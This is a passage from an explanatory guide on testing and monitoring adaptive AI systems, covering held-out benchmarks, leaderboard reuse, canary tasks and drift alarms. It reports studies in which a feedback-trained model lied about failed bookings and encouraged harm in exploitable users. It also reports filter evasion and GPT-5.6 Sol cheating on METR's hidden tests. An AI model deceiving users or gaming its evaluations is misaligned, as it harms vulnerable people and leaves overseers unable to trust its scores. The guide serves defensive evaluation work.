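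*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn this strategy through training. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. Companies have reason to use such reactions because they are free to collect, and OpenAI used thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew.

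In the simplest experiments, every user gave feedback the model could exploit. One group of users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. These users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In other experiments, it encouraged drug use or violence, played down the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions.

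In a further experiment with the therapy-like conversations, only some users were exploitable. Each conversation began with background that described exploitable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others appropriately. The result held when the background didn't describe anyone as gullible, so the model could identify exploitable users from other cues.

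Standard benchmarks mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The scores often did not change, even for models trained only on exploitable users. Models trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model. The benchmarks' prompts presumably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

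Two attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. In one, researchers added ordinary safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. An operator who relied on those scores would have thought the model was getting safer.

In the other, a second language model removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter recognised open encouragement of harm well but subtle steering poorly. Training therefore favoured the tactics the filter missed, much as Sakana's search favoured kernels that avoided its correctness check.

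Williams and colleagues repeated the main result with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't depend on one small model. They did not test real users, and they admit that the feedback in one set of experiments was unrealistic. They point to a study published at about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human annotators' feedback learned to mislead people about factual and coding questions. That supports the general mechanism, but those models had no personal details about the annotators with which to single out the easiest to mislead.

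These experiments weaken Cursor's argument but don't refute it. Programmers can often see whether code runs, which makes them harder to fool than someone who wants approval for a bad decision. But some programmers check less than others, and their requests may reveal which ones do. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. These could suit each customer better, but could also learn what that customer fails to check.

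Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious outputs from the conversations used in training, where the cues are present. Measuring approval separately for different groups of users would also help, since approval among the 20 users in the example above rises from 20% to 90%. Reviewers could start with conversations from any group whose approval has risen unusually fast.

### A prompt optimiser with six cases

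Evaluation scores avoid the problem of persuadable users because experts fix the right answers in advance. But the scores can still mislead an optimiser if the test contains too few of the cases that matter. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, using Pythia, a program that rewrites its own prompts. Pythia had to decide from doctors' notes whether each patient had a certain symptom.

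Pythia started with a prompt containing only the symptom's name. It classified 200 development notes and compared the results with clinicians' labels. If it missed too many cases, it explained each miss in writing and used the explanations to loosen the prompt. If it raised too many false alarms, it tightened the prompt the same way. It did this for seven iterations. The researchers also tested every version on 200 separate validation notes.

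One of the symptoms was brain fog after COVID-19, which appeared in 3% of notes. The validation set of 200 notes contained six cases. In two of the seven iterations, the prompt found none of them, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. Answering "no" every time would have been 97% accurate. A prompt that finds no cases and is 95% accurate is worse than that, because it has also raised four false alarms.

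Pythia worked towards minimum levels of sensitivity (the share of cases found) and specificity. It also tracked F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct and is zero when a prompt finds no cases. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary by the same research group, suggests that Pythia became too cautious because it was optimising for better performance metrics, and warns that most systems optimise accuracy. Accuracy wasn't Pythia's target, so it didn't cause the failure, although it would have hidden the failure from anyone monitoring the system.

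The cause was overcorrection. After false alarms, Pythia added exclusions that also ruled out real cases, and when it tried to recover those cases, the false alarms returned. With six cases, finding or missing one changed the measured sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Pythia had a simple gate that restored the previous prompt if F1 on the development notes fell, and treated the failed prompt as an example to avoid. The gate didn't prevent the overcorrection, perhaps because it used the same few cases that had shaped the prompts.

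The researchers tried two remedies. A "guiding agent" monitored the process and directed Pythia to switch approaches whenever results failed to improve. A "selector agent" picked the best of the seven iterations after they had all finished. The table gives F1 on the validation notes.

| Symptom | Share of notes | First iteration, chosen by the selector | Last iteration | With the guiding agent | Best iteration in hindsight |
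|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

When steered, Pythia reached its highest F1 for brain fog on the development notes, 0.47, but found no cases of it in the validation notes. For the other two symptoms, steering did better than keeping the last iteration, and for shortness of breath it equalled the selector. The hospital's summary claims that steering intensified the swings, but the paper reports smaller swings on the development notes, though with worse overfitting. The experiment tested only one kind of intervention, so it doesn't show that intervening is always a mistake.

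Cagan and colleagues also report that instability was worse for rarer symptoms. The swings in sensitivity fit that pattern, but F1 fell more for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, than for chest pain. The test used one model and notes from a single institution.

The selector used only the development notes to choose the prompt with the highest F1, so its validation scores are a fair test of its choices. But it chose the first iteration for all three symptoms, so skipping the other six iterations would have given the same results. The claim that the selected prompt beat an expert word list by 331% on brain fog also needs caution, because the word list flagged every note.

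The paper suggests that choosing a prompt afterwards is safer because Pythia wrote its prompts without access to the selection criterion. This is only partly true, since Pythia used F1 on the same development notes to decide when to return to an earlier prompt. Choosing the best of seven versions is also a form of best-of-*n*, so it can favour a prompt that was merely lucky. Suppose each of seven prompts has a 50% chance of finding any given case. If the development set has six cases and all results are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one prompt will find five or more. The selector would prefer that prompt, although it is no better than the others. With 100 cases, it would be practically impossible for any of the prompts to find five-sixths of them by luck.

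If the researchers had chosen the prompt by its score on the validation notes, they would have picked the second iteration for brain fog, and the reported F1 would have risen from 0.25 to 0.44. But they would then have used the same notes to choose the prompt and to judge it, so some of the improvement might have been luck. To find out how much, they would have needed a third set of notes with enough cases of brain fog to tell the prompts apart.

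## Building a held-out benchmark and keeping it held out

A held-out benchmark gives an operator a permanent supply of cases like the third set of notes that Pythia's developers would have needed. The refund shop could build one for its assistant like this:

1. Sample tasks from real use. The shop draws 1,000 customer questions at random from its logs, and someone writes the correct answer to each from the returns policy. Staff who pick examples by hand tend to choose clear ones.
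2. Add rare and costly cases. A random thousand may contain no threats of legal action and only a handful of disputed sale returns. The shop should score these extra cases separately, so that the main score still describes ordinary use.
3. Keep solved tasks as a regression set. If the assistant gets a task right on five runs out of five, the shop adds it to a set that every later version must still pass. One success isn't enough, because a task that the assistant gets right half the time could enter by luck and then look like a regression.
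4. Seal part of the set. Developers may use 500 of the random tasks for tuning, and only the release test can read the other 500. The shop divides the tasks by customer, so that two messages about the same parcel don't end up on opposite sides.
5. Log every look at the sealed tasks, including who ran which version, what score they saw and what they changed afterwards.
6. Renew the sealed tasks. Every few months the shop replaces some of them with recent questions, and runs the frozen baseline on both the old and the new ones. If the live version's lead over the baseline is clearly smaller on the new tasks, the old ones have probably influenced the tuning.

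Making a benchmark larger doesn't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code passed several weeks of tests before a broader set of evaluations showed that it lowered performance.

### How large a drop the benchmark can show

A score on 500 tasks depends partly on which 500 the shop drew. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one random sample to another. For tasks marked right or wrong, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. At 70% success on 500 tasks, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. If two versions with about that success rate are tested on separate samples of 500, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points, because both scores vary.

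A half-point drop from one update is therefore too small to detect, and twenty such updates can each pass while the assistant falls from 70% to 60%. Comparing the twentieth version with the frozen baseline would show that drop, which is more than three standard errors. The shop should rerun the baseline for each comparison rather than rely on its old score, because the tools, the marking or the customers' questions may have changed since.

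A rule of thumb gives the number of tasks needed to detect a drop of size *d*:

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² for each version

The 16 comes from two common choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real drop. Together they require the drop *d* to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of the difference is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so solving for *n* gives *n* = 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where 2 × 2.8² is about 16. With 500 tasks and 70% success, the smallest drop the shop can reliably detect is about 8 points.

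Testing both versions on the same tasks makes smaller drops detectable. Suppose the old version solves 350 of the 500 tasks and the new one solves 325, a drop of five points. If each version had been tested on a separate sample of tasks, the drop would be 1.7 standard errors, which could be luck. But suppose they were tested on the same tasks, and both solved 310 and both failed 135. Of the other 55 tasks, 40 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference is now about 1.5 points, so the drop is 3.4 standard errors. Separate samples would need about four times as many tasks per version to give the same precision.

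For paired tests, the rule becomes roughly *n* = 8*s*/*d*², where *s* is the share of tasks that only one of the two versions solves. The table uses the 11% from this example.

| Drop to detect | Tasks per version, separate samples | Tasks per version, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 336 | 88 |
| 5 points | 1,344 | 352 |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 2,200 |
| 0.5 points | 134,400 | 35,200 |

Even with pairing, few teams could mark enough tasks to catch a half-point loss directly, so they still need the frozen baseline.

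Pairing helps whenever the same tasks are easy or hard for both versions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls it a "free" gain in precision and recommends it wherever possible. By his formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' scores halves the variance (the square of the standard error). His worked example gives a reduction of one third, which seems to be an arithmetic error.

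These formulas assume that each task is drawn independently. If the shop's 500 tasks are 100 questions in five wordings each, an assistant that misunderstands one wording will probably misunderstand the other four. Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks by treating each group of related questions as a unit. The corrected standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.9 times the naive one on a set of maths problems translated into several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

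Language models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In an example by Miller with tasks of evenly spread difficulty, two runs per task cut the variance of a score by a third, and four runs cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds in that example, because the variance from the choice of tasks remains. In a paired comparison of two similar versions, most of that remaining variance cancels, so repeated runs help more.

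Developers sometimes set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero for testing. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour they want to measure and can make the score less precise. A better check on the whole procedure is to compare the frozen baseline with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with two samples from one model. The test is faulty if it often finds a significant difference in such comparisons.

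### How reuse spoils a test

The arithmetic so far assumes that nobody chose the version because of its score on the same tasks. Suppose the shop tries 100 prompts, each with a true success rate of 70%. If luck affects each score independently, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors above that rate, or about 75% on 500 tasks. The shop would report a five-point improvement even though the prompt is no better than the others. If the prompts succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, their scores are correlated and the false gain is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75, it would be about two and a half points.

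Some ways of reusing a test do more damage than picking a winner. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning contests, where entrants submit answers to test cases and see their scores on a leaderboard. In the paper's simulation, the test had 12,000 yes-or-no cases, and the public leaderboard used 4,000 of them. The attacker submits lists of random answers, keeps every list that scores at least 50%, and then answers each case with the majority vote of those lists.

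Each surviving list typically beats chance by only about 0.6 percentage points on the 4,000 scored cases. By a rough calculation, the combined vote of 400 random lists would be right on about 57% of those cases, while the best single list would be right on a little over 52%. But on the other 8,000 cases, the combined vote is right half the time, because the attacker has learned nothing about them.

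An honest developer who would never submit random answers can still do much the same thing by running an automatic prompt optimiser that keeps every added sentence that raises the score a little and combines them all.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that gives such an attacker very little to work with. It works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a step size, for example 2 points.
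2. A developer submits a version, and a program scores it on the sealed tasks.
3. If the score beats the best published score by more than the step, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest step, as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the program shows the developer the old best score again.

Here is how it would treat six versions of the shop's assistant:

| Version | Actual score | Score the developer sees |
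|---|---|---|
| A | 70.2% | 70% |
| B | 71.4% | 70% |
| C | 72.6% | 72% |
| D | 69.0% | 72% |
| E | 73.8% | 72% |
| F | 74.6% | 74% |

The developer can't tell that E did much better than D, so neither result helps them fit the next version to these particular tasks. With steps of 2 points, the published score can rise at most 50 times, however many versions the developer submits.

On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the Ladder's error that is proportional to the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test cases. The same increase in submissions raises that limit by about a quarter.

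They also give a version that needs no fixed step and publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than the standard error of the paired difference. They call this test a heuristic because repeated use breaks the assumptions behind it, but in their simulated attack it kept the error close to what chance alone would produce.

The guarantee assumes that each developer has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that gives each of ten teams its own Ladder on the same sealed tasks therefore needs about ten times as many test cases.

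For someone running an adaptive AI system, the Ladder has a more basic limitation, which is that it shows progress but hides regressions. Version D was worse than A, yet the developer saw 72%. The shop would still need to compare each version with the frozen baseline separately before release.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use a similar idea to check scores that a developer has already measured on open data. Their method, Thresholdout, needs an open set and a sealed one:

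1. The developer measures a version on the open tasks and submits it.
2. A program scores it on the sealed tasks and compares the two results.
3. If they are close, the program confirms that they agree and reveals nothing else.
4. If they differ too much, the developer has overfitted to the open tasks. The program then returns a score with carefully chosen random noise added, which hides the details of individual sealed tasks.

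As long as the developer rarely overfits, the number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the sealed set. Only mismatches use up the program's budget, which grows with the square of that size.

A second method in the paper answers questions that have few possible answers, such as whether a version passes. Suppose the shop's gate reports only "pass" or "fail". Twenty answers can form about a million (2²⁰) sequences, so a developer who reacts to them by any fixed plan can arrive at only about a million versions. For a version chosen in advance, the chance that its score on 1,000 sealed tasks is wrong by ten points or more is at most 4 in a billion, so the chance that this happens to any of the million is at most about 0.4%. Exact scores can each take 1,001 values, which would allow so many more sequences that the same calculation would guarantee nothing.

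With 500 tasks, it would guarantee nothing even for pass-or-fail answers. These worst-case limits hold even against someone trying to exploit the test, so they are a poor guide to how much overfitting to expect from ordinary use.

### Why contests overfit less than expected

Ordinary reuse of a benchmark has turned out to be fairly harmless. Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on a contest on the website Kaggle, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. The public leaderboard used 3,600 cases, and Kaggle kept 8,400 for the final ranking. After 1,785 submissions, the leading entries did no better on the public cases than on the private ones, and if anything slightly worse. The Ladder would have produced almost the same rankings. Later studies of many more Kaggle contests and the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet also found little overfitting from reuse. When researchers collected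 new test images for ImageNet, models scored lower on them, but the best models on the old images were generally still the best.

One explanation is that people tend to check only whether a new entry scores well above the previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that a contestant who does this learns no more than the Ladder would reveal. The leading entries in the photograph contest also made many of the same mistakes, so their scores differed less by chance, and choosing the highest score selected less for luck.

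An adaptive AI system may have neither protection. The contest averaged about nine submissions per team on 3,600 public cases. An automatic optimiser can test thousands of prompts on 200 cases and keep every change that raises the score, however slightly. The contests are good evidence that people can check their scores a modest number of times with little harm, but they don't show that an optimiser can safely do so thousands of times. The shop should let the optimiser use only the open tasks and check its final choice once on the sealed ones.

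### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also fail because a model has seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had looked into the remaining failures.

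It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One checked repairs to three separate faults although the description covered only one.
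- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The audit covered only tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set. Those 82 problems still make up 16% of the 500. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark could score at most about 84%.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did both when given only a task's ID.

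The flawed tests gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers, because a model that has memorised the original repair can also reproduce the arbitrary name that a narrow test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled the project's release notes, which mentioned a setting that the task description had left out. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score, and its evidence shows only that each model had seen some of the tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

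OpenAI recommends that experts write the tasks privately, that developers password-protect any tasks they share, and that trained reviewers judge the answers. Benchmark authors can also put a canary string in their files, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. The string works only if developers filter for it.

The shop's tasks are private, but testing the assistant could still leak them. If its answers to the sealed questions go into the ordinary logs, the next retraining may include them, or the assistant's memory may save them as examples. The shop should keep test logs where no update can read them, clear anything the assistant saved during a test, and exclude the original customer conversations from training.

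The audit is also a reason to check the marking. If the shop's test accepts only the exact words "14 days", it will reject "two weeks". Before using the benchmark, someone should read a sample of the failures to check that the answers were wrong, and a sample of the passes too, since a test can also accept wrong answers.

### Testing each lesson before an agent keeps it

An agent that writes itself a new rule after every job can't wait for a quarterly benchmark. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose a gate for single updates, which they call Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution. The agent has to write each rule in a form that others can test. It specifies when the rule applies, what to do, what should happen as a result, and which program can check it. The gate then applies the rule temporarily and compares the agent with and without it on three sets of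 tasks:

- Eight transfer tasks, where the rule ought to help but the details differ from the job that inspired it.
- Sixteen falsification tasks, chosen to make the rule fail. Some look similar to the original job but call for different behaviour.
- Sixteen regression tasks, which the agent already solves.

The agent keeps the rule only if the average score on the transfer tasks rises by at least 3 points, the rule fails on at most 5% of the falsification tasks, and the average loss on the regression tasks is at most 1 point. If the rule helps but is too broad, the agent may narrow it once and try again.

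For example, an agent in AppWorld learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user says "reschedule". This rule raised the transfer score by 10.4 points but failed three of the 16 falsification tasks, because some users wanted to create a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. The agent then limited the rule to cases with exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. The narrower rule raised the score by 7.6 points and passed all 16 tasks, so the agent kept it. The gate rejected another rule, which told an agent to obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking what the user had asked for. That rule helped on the transfer tasks but failed five of 16 falsification tasks.

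In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 proposed rules. It rejected 101 others that a gate testing only for improvement would have accepted. Those 101 rules failed an average of 23% of their falsification tasks.

Tang and colleagues mainly compared the gate with ACE, in which an agent keeps revising a playbook of lessons without this gate. Both methods used the model DeepSeek-V3.1. On AppWorld, agents with the gate completed 78.8% of tasks on average, compared with 68.2% for ACE. On simulated customer service for shops, they succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 66.5%. The next table adds results from WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and results with parts of the gate removed. A harmful update is a rule the agent kept that made it perform worse on separate tasks.

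| Method | WebArena success | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 39.8% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Without falsification tasks | 37.4% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Without regression tasks | 38.2% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Language model as judge | 36.7% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| ACE | 26.4% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |

Removing the falsification tasks nearly tripled the share of harmful updates but lowered success on WebArena by only 2.4 points. An operator who watched only task success could easily miss the difference. The table also shows that the agent kept most of its 13-point lead over ACE without either set of tests, so some of that lead must come from other parts of the design, such as the structured rules. The lead over CER, a stronger web agent, was 2.5 points when both agents used GPT-4o. The failure rates are low partly because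 the gate selects rules by the same kind of test, which makes the rate of harmful updates better evidence.

The sets are too small to show that a rule meets the limits. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a rule must pass every falsification task to meet the 5% limit. A rule that fails on 10% of such tasks still has a 19% chance of passing them all. It would take 59 passes in a row to be 95% sure that a single rule fails less than 5% of the time. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate that allows for chance, but the gate in their experiments used the raw rates. With three candidate rules, the stricter gate would require roughly 200 falsification tasks without a failure. The proof also requires fresh tasks for the final decision, because a rule narrowed to fit 16 known tasks will pass them.

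Losses can also build up across rules. The gate compares each rule with the current agent, and the regression set includes only tasks that the current agent solves. If a rule makes the agent fail a task it used to solve, later regression sets no longer include that task. A permanent regression set and a frozen baseline would catch these losses.

The method needs tasks that a program can check, and the gate leaves out any that it can't score reliably. The shop could use the method for a rule about return periods, because a program can compare the date in the answer with the policy, but not for a rule about how to apologise to an angry customer. A language model could judge a wider range of rules, but the share of harmful updates in the experiment rose from 3.6% to 9.4% when one replaced the program.

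### Deciding how to count cheating

A checking program can also be fooled, and then the score depends on what the evaluator does about it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs:

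| How METR counted cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code it had hidden there, which revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

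Excluding attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those attempts as failures could underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The same choice can reverse a release decision. Suppose the shop's frozen baseline solves 350 of 500 tasks without cheating, or 70%. A new version solves 340 without cheating, fails 130, and passes 30 by finding the answer file. It scores 68% if cheating counts as failure, but 72% if the shop leaves those tasks out and 74% if it counts them as successes. The shop should choose the rule before the test, count cheating as failure when deciding on a release, and report the number of cheated tasks beside the score. Someone should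 also read the transcripts of surprising successes, because the count includes only detected cheating.

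## Running canary tasks on the live system

A version can pass every test before release and still give customers bad answers, because tests usually reach the model by a simpler route than customers do. When someone asks the refund assistant a question, one program chooses a server, another adds the standing instructions and any notes from memory, and a cache may supply some of the computation. Any of these can change after the release. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

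The shop repeatedly sends canary tasks to the live assistant, so they check the whole route. Unlike customers' questions during a canary release, these tasks have answers the shop knows in advance. Canary strings help keep test files out of training data but don't measure how well a live system works.

### Faults outside the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. All three were in the systems that serve the models to users.

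| Fault | In force | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | From 5 August until a fix rolled out between 4 and 18 September | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long conversations |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Token selection | From late August, withdrawn on 4 and 12 September | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token |

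The routing bug at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than others. On Amazon's cloud service, the share never rose above 0.18%.

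Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small canary groups first. It says that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy tests. It doesn't separately explain why the canary groups revealed nothing, but the fault may have affected too few requests at first. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server is 20 percentage points less likely to get a good answer. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall share of good answers falls by 0.16 percentage points, which is too little to detect in a small group of users. A later change made the fault worse, and with 16% of requests affected the drop is 3.2 points, but any check on the original change would have ended long before then.

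The token-selection bug was also hard to reproduce because it depended on how many requests a server was processing together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, but engineers removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which is a form of running canary tasks. These checks can catch a bug only if they recreate the conditions that trigger it. The Claude Code bug of 2026, for example, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

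### Choosing and sending the tasks

The shop could set up its canary tasks like this:

1. Choose about 100 tasks and freeze them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set of core workflows and past failures. The shop would include its sale-return question, a disputed parcel, a long conversation, and a customer who comes back after a break. It should mark the facts in each answer and ignore differences in wording.
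2. Send the tasks as a customer would, from ordinary accounts and through the public website. Each run should start a new session, since a session may stay on one server. Changing a harmless detail, such as the order number, prevents a cache from returning an old answer.
3. Log which server, model version, instructions and memory entries produced each answer. When OpenAI compared results across its hardware in 2025, it found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and it removed them. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an account of an investigation into OpenAI's coding agent, adds that the company moved all its staff to the same setup as outside users.
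4. Spread the runs over the day and night, because some faults appear only under heavy load. Run the whole set again whenever the model, the instructions, the search system or the underlying documents change.
5. Keep the answers out of training data, ratings and shared memory, as with the sealed benchmark. This matters even more here, because 200 canary runs a day would make up 58% of the shop's logs. The label that excludes these runs should exist only in the shop's records. If the model can see it, it may learn to treat those questions differently.
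6. Restore each test account's memory to a fixed starting point after a run. The account needs some memory, or the tasks wouldn't test that part of the system.
7. Every month, send some new questions of the same kinds. If the assistant's lead on the canary tasks over the new ones keeps growing, replace the canary tasks, running old and new sets side by side for a few weeks so that the record has no gap.
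8. Write down the alarm rule before the first run, and decide who will respond.

### When to raise an alarm

Suppose the assistant passes 70% of its canary runs and a fault lowers this to 67%. By the sample-size rule for benchmarks, the shop needs about 3,700 runs from before the fault and as many from after it to detect the drop. At 200 runs a day, collecting the later runs would take nearly three weeks. One day's score has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a three-point fall is within normal daily variation.

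A cumulative-sum test adds up small shortfalls from day to day. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes one for systems that change themselves. For the shop, the rule could be:

new total = old total + (70 − today's score) − 1.5, or zero if that is negative

The 1.5 is half the fall the shop wants to catch. It pulls the total back towards zero while the assistant is working properly. In this example, the fault begins on day 4 and the shop raises an alarm when the total reaches 14.

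| Day | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 68.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 72.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 66.0% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 63.5% | 7.5 |
| 7 | 69.0% | 7.0 |
| 8 | 65.5% | 10.0 |
| 9 | 67.5% | 11.0 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 14.5 (alarm) |

The worst of these scores is two standard errors below 70%. A score that low happens by chance about once in 44 days, so an alarm based on single days would either miss this fault or give frequent false alarms. By a standard approximation, the cumulative-sum rule gives a false alarm about once a year. It catches a three-point fall after ten days on average and a ten-point fall after two.

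Statisticians have proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no rule has a shorter worst-case average delay than the cumulative sum. The proof assumes that the operator knows how scores behave before and after the fault, which is only roughly true here. The shop also needs months of earlier runs to know that the normal rate is 70%. An ordinary comparison against that rate would need only about nine days of new runs, but the shop would have to start counting on the day the fault began, whereas it can use the cumulative sum without knowing that day.

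The figure of 3,700 applies when the tasks are new each time. Reusing the same tasks helps here, as it does in a benchmark. Suppose the assistant always passes half of the tasks, never passes a tenth, and passes the remaining 40% about half the time. Only that last group makes the score vary from day to day. If the fault also affects only that group, the shop can run just those tasks and look for a drop in their pass rate from 50% to 42.5%.

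| What the shop runs, 200 times a day | Days of new runs for a before-and-after comparison | Average delay with a cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| New random tasks | 19 | 10 days |
| The same tasks every day | 9 | 5 days |
| Only the tasks with uncertain results | 4 | 2 to 3 days |

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reach the same conclusion for comparing two versions of a model, and recommend removing tasks whose results are unlikely to differ. They cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative tasks. Their test looks only at tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If the new version is no worse, either version is equally likely to be the one that passes each of these tasks. They attributed a fall of 0.79% in a compressed Llama model to real damage, because the probability of chance alone producing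 such a result was about 1 in 60,000. With enough tasks, the test can detect falls as small as 0.3%. But the shop shouldn't remove every task that the assistant always passes, because a new kind of fault may make it fail those.

The shop could apply this test by running its frozen baseline on the canary tasks every day alongside the live version. But if both versions use the same servers, a routing fault lowers both scores and doesn't show up in the difference between them. The shop should therefore track both the live version's score, which can reveal a fault anywhere along the route, and its lead over the baseline, which shows whether the updates are doing harm.

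A normal score is also harder to define when the system keeps adapting. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents keep learning after release. If a good update raises the pass rate to 74%, the shop should replace 70 with 74 in its formula, or it won't notice if the gain disappears. As with a quality floor, it should never lower the number automatically.

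### Detecting a changed model

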